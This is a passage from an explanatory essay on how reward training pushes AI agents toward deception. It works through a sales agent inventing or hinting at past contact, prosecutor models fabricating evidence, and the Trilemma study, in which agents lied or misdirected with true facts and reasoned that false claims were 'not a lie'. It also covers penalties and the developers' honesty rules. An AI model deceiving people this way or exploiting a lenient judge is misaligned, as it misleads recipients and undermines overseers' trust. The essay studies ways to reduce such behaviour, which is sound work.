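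One likely reason is that a coercive sentence is easy to spot and adds little to an argument, so a model can drop it with little loss, whereas an invented witness supplies evidence the case lacks. The design of the penalty may also have contributed. The penalty is 0.3 if a game contains any false information, however much, so once a prosecutor has invented one document, inventing five more adds no further penalty. Under the same rule, a sales agent would receive the same penalty for inventing a call, a quote and an approval as for inventing the call alone.

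Teaching the prosecutors to recognise fabrications had barely changed how they behaved, and models trained with the penalty fabricated less without getting much better at recognising fabrications. To reduce fabrication, an operator therefore has to change what the agent gains by a false claim rather than teach it to tell true from false.

The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because the same judge model set the penalty and measured the result. A prosecutor could have learned to mislead in ways that this judge misses. The human check of the judge's verdicts included penalised models only from step 100, halfway through training. The judge is also lenient on doubtful claims, which a prosecutor could exploit during training.

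An operator who borrowed the guidance would also need to edit its entries on past interactions and shared history so that they apply only when the contact record contains that history. Without that condition, an agent following the guidance could appeal to a shared history that doesn't exist in its first email to Dana.

### What a penalty does to the emails

Suppose the software seller adds the same penalty of 0.3 to its reward for bookings. A judge model reads each email and catches 25% of the false claims about March but only 2% of the hints, and it never flags an honest email. Like the booking rates, these percentages are illustrative. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 for a false claim and 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 for a hint.

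The rest of the calculation works as before, with β at 0.01, the value Wei and colleagues used for the corresponding term. Compared with an honest opening, the false call gains 0.04 in bookings but loses 0.075, for a net of −0.035. Dividing by β gives −3.5, and e^−3.5 is about 0.03. The hint gains 0.03 and loses 0.006, for a net of 0.024, and e^2.4 is about 11.

| Opening | Share before training | Trained on bookings alone | Trained with the penalty |
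|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98% | 57% | 90% |
| False call in March | 1% | 32% | 0.03% |
| "How have you been?" | 1% | 12% | 10% |

The explicit lie almost disappears, even though the judge misses three out of four. It only has to be caught often enough for the expected penalty to exceed the extra bookings, which happens when

0.3 × catch rate > 0.04,

or above about 13%. For the hint, the threshold is even lower, at 10%, because the hint earns less. But a judge that looks for false statements will rarely flag a greeting, so hints end up ten times as common as they were at the start.

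The penalty pushes the agent into hints only if the judge catches fewer than about 1.5% of them. At a catch rate of 2%, the hints' final share is slightly lower than it would be with no penalty. If the judge missed every hint, their share would rise to 17%, because the emails that would otherwise have mentioned March have to open in some other way.

Raising the penalty from 0.3 to 1.5 would cancel the hint's advantage even at a 2% catch rate, but a single mistaken flag would then cancel out what 15 honest emails earn on average. The agent would learn to avoid anything that might set off the judge, including true references to past dealings with old customers. Whether a penalty works depends on the difference between how often the judge flags bad emails and how often it flags good ones. No penalty, however large, can make up for a judge that reads only the words "How have you been?" and so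 can't distinguish a stranger from a customer of ten years.

### Misleading with true facts

The concern about hints is a practical one, because agents that deceive may mostly do so without stating falsehoods. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) found this in a simulated company in *Trilemma*. Four employees had each told a personal AI agent to settle who would do which task. Two of them, Alice and Carol, had privately told colleagues that they avoided working with a third, Bob, because of repeated harassment, but either Alice or Carol had to work with him. Their agents could read these messages and had instructions not to reveal them, while the agent chairing the discussion kept asking for concrete reasons.

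Nobody had told the agents to lie, but 41 of the 135 that tried to keep their employee away from Bob made false claims, usually about how well the other task suited her. Another 66 made no false claim but misdirected, presenting a true consideration as if it were the real reason. The remaining 28 did neither. Only eight of the 41 invented something outright. Most of the others took a real past project and drew a conclusion from it that contradicted what they had read.

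A variation on the experiment shows that such misdirection can look ordinary. A colleague asked whether Alice was free at four o'clock, and shortly afterwards Bob proposed the same hour for their first meeting. In eight runs out of ten, Alice's agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, treated the colleague's request as a fixed commitment and used it as a reason to avoid Bob's task. The appointment was just as real when Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, but her agent then usually asked the colleague to move it.

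Telling agents not to lie didn't help much. Taraz and colleagues added "never lie on Alice's behalf" to the instructions of 100 agents, and the number that made false claims and the number that misdirected each changed by only a few. However, more of the agents that made false claims did so without first acknowledging in their written reasoning that the claims were false. Agents that did acknowledge it generally convinced themselves that the objection didn't hold. One reasoned that calling Carol a strong fit would contradict the evidence, but later concluded that doing so was "not a lie".

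The experiment also shows how a rule against one kind of misconduct can push agents into another. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of agents disclosed the private reason and 38% did not deceive at all. A strict confidentiality instruction cut disclosure to 1%, but because it took away an honest option, the share that did not deceive at all also fell, to 21%.

This was a single scenario, in which agents had a good reason to keep a secret and no training for persuasion, so the percentages are weak evidence about sales. The general pattern is more likely to apply. The seller's agent might find that Dana's address received a newsletter in March and write "I'm following up on what we sent you in March." Every word is true, so a penalty on false statements would not apply, but she may well take it to mean that somebody had contacted her personally.

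### Penalising the false belief

An alternative is to penalise what the recipient comes to believe. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, devised a measure for this that they call belief misalignment. They write down the relevant facts, estimate how strongly the listener believes each one before and after the conversation, and compare:

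belief misalignment = (distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) ÷ number of messages from the speaker.

Suppose a house has no garage, but a buyer initially puts the probability that it has one at 0.5. If the seller talks warmly about parking and the buyer's estimate rises to 0.9, the buyer's belief has moved 0.4 further from the truth, whether or not the seller said "garage". In a test with 20 people who rated 60 conversations, measuring this shift in belief correlated more strongly with their judgments of deception (0.79) than counting false statements did (0.61).

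Abdulhai and colleagues then used the measure to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the house-viewing task that Wei and colleagues later borrowed. In the table, PPO, REINFORCE and KTO are training algorithms, and the scores range from 0 to 1.

| Version of the model | Task score | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version that follows instructions | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
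| KTO, for task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| REINFORCE, against deception | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's main result is that PPO reduced deception by 77.6% compared with the standard version "without significant sacrifice to task performance". However, the task score fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. The honesty penalty may not have caused the fall, because the model trained only for task success, without PPO, did no better than 0.40. The published results don't include a PPO model trained only for task success, which would have shown whether it did. Task scores also varied a good deal from one conversation to the next.

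Imitating filtered conversations seems to offer the best trade-off, since it halved belief misalignment with almost no drop in task score. However, these models were not later trained on outcomes alone, which is the stage when the clean examples in the courtroom experiment lost their effect. The two results are consistent if examples can easily make a model honest but don't reliably keep it honest once training rewards lying.

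Neither instruction tuning nor a request for honesty reliably reduced deception. Abdulhai and colleagues compared raw models with the versions their developers had tuned to follow instructions. The tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama misled listeners far less than its raw version about nutrition (0.13 against 0.44) but more about houses (0.49 against 0.37). When two larger models were told to be truthful about the house, one was less deceptive and the other slightly more.

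A developer could apply the measure to Dana by adding one fact to the list, "the seller has been in contact with Dana before", and marking it false. Suppose "How have you been?" raises a simulated Dana's belief in earlier contact from 5% to 40%. With a weight of 0.3, the penalty is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, more than three times the reward the hint adds through extra bookings. The newsletter email would lose reward in the same way if the listed fact referred to a personal conversation.

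A penalty on false beliefs only works if the simulated listener draws the conclusions that a person would. A model that treats "How have you been?" as an empty pleasantry would miss the hint of a shared past. A person might also reply out of politeness without believing anything about the past. The hint would then win bookings without creating a false belief, so there would be nothing to penalize.

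### Rewards for a sales agent

A reward designed to discourage this tactic could check the agent's claims against the contact record. In a simulated sales conversation, the developer writes the record, so it has none of the gaps that make a real one unreliable. The agent would lose a fixed amount of reward for each statement about past dealings that matches no entry, so repeated lies would add to the penalty. The closest tested equivalent is the courtroom penalty, which compared claims with a complete list of evidence rather than contacts.

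Such training has to include existing customers. If every simulated recipient is a stranger, the agent can avoid all penalties by never mentioning the past, and it would then treat even a customer of ten years as a new contact. The agent could also learn to create a record of past contact by sending someone a one-line email on Monday, then writing "following up on our earlier exchange" on Thursday. The developer could prevent that by counting a contact as shared history only if the recipient took part in it.

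If the simulated recipients checked claims, lying would earn less reward in the first place. The juror in Wei and colleagues' game had no evidence file to consult, but a developer could give the model that plays Dana a call log to search. If that model checks half of the claims about March and declines whenever the log is empty, the false call's booking rate drops from 14% to 7%. With the same formula and no penalty, the false call would shrink from 1% of emails to about 0.04%. Hints would rise to 17%, though, because a log search cannot refute a greeting. Real customers might check much less, but the trained agent cannot learn this unless someone continues to train it on their responses.

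Delayed rewards depend on what happens after the booking. The agent would receive its reward of 1 only if Dana attends the demonstration, and it would lose reward if she complains or withdraws her consent to be contacted. This brings the agent's incentives closer to the company's, but the signal arrives late, and it is weak because few people would complain about a line like "How have you been?" If one recipient in a hundred complains about the March email, the penalty for each complaint must exceed the reward for four bookings before the false claim stops increasing the agent's total reward.

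An agent that loses reward for complaints could also learn to choose people who seldom complain, or to talk people out of complaining. Wei and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human feedback made models more deceptive. In simulation, a developer need not wait for complaints. After Dana books a demonstration, the developer can show the model playing her the true contact record, ask whether she still wants the demonstration, and count the booking only if she says yes. This check would also penalize hints of shared history, if the model playing Dana is realistic enough to object to them.

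Neither Wei and colleagues nor Abdulhai and colleagues tried delayed rewards or recipients who had their own records. They did test demonstrations, which for a sales agent would be emails that openly say this is a first contact and give an accurate reason to reply. Besides displacing the lie, demonstrations can give the agent a better honest email to learn from. The agent in the worked example has so far had no such email to discover, so all of its improvement had to come from pretending to know people.

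Suppose demonstrations teach the agent a better honest email, which starts at 5% of its messages and gets a booking 13% of the time. Callers who openly said they were cold calling did well in Gong's data, which makes this plausible. After training with the penalty, the new email would make up 49% of messages, the older honest one 45%, hints 5%, and the false call almost nothing. The overall booking rate would be 11.6%, the same as the agent reached by lying.

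This suggests that honesty makes a model much less persuasive only when it has no honest arguments that work. The small prosecutor models had few such arguments until they copied a better advocate. A current model selling a decent product probably has more, but that is an extrapolation from two games played by small models.

### What developers' rules promise to outsiders

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave. A rule that protects only users would not cover Dana, because she neither deploys the agent nor gives it instructions.

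*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have, covers Dana's case fairly directly. It says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including by creating false impressions through technically true statements. It also says Claude should be honest with the other side in a negotiation while representing only its own client. Under these rules, Claude could not mention a March call that never took place, or hint to Dana that there had been one.

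OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, framed its honesty rule mainly as not misleading the user, and covered people outside the conversation chiefly through a separate rule about side effects. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, rests on five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", and says care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A false claim to Dana would violate both values, but they are broad, and Anthropic's sentence about "anyone" leaves less room for argument.

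The rule on side effects has become easier to override. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI moved it from the root level, which only the Spec itself can set, to the user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. He also reports an AI model's opinion that this changes little in practice. The change may also matter little to Dana because a lie that wins a booking is the agent's method rather than a side effect. Mowshowitz also questions why a new root-level passage, which tells the model to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, doesn't cover direct effects too. One example of a direct effect would be a lie told to a supplier because the supplier seems fictional.

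Both companies admit that their models fall short of these documents. Anthropic warns on its *Claude's Constitution* web page that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In the *Trilemma* experiment, Claude Opus 5, released half a year after the constitution, made false claims in 4 of 20 cases and misdirected in another 11, although the constitution rules out misleading people with true statements. Taraz and colleagues could not read its full reasoning, so they judged its misdirection by a looser standard than they used for the open-weight models.

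Anthropic says it wrote the constitution for its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The constitution also does not bind a company that trains an open-weight model by rewarding it for bookings, as the software seller might. That company would have to write its own rule about claims of earlier contact and build it into the reward.
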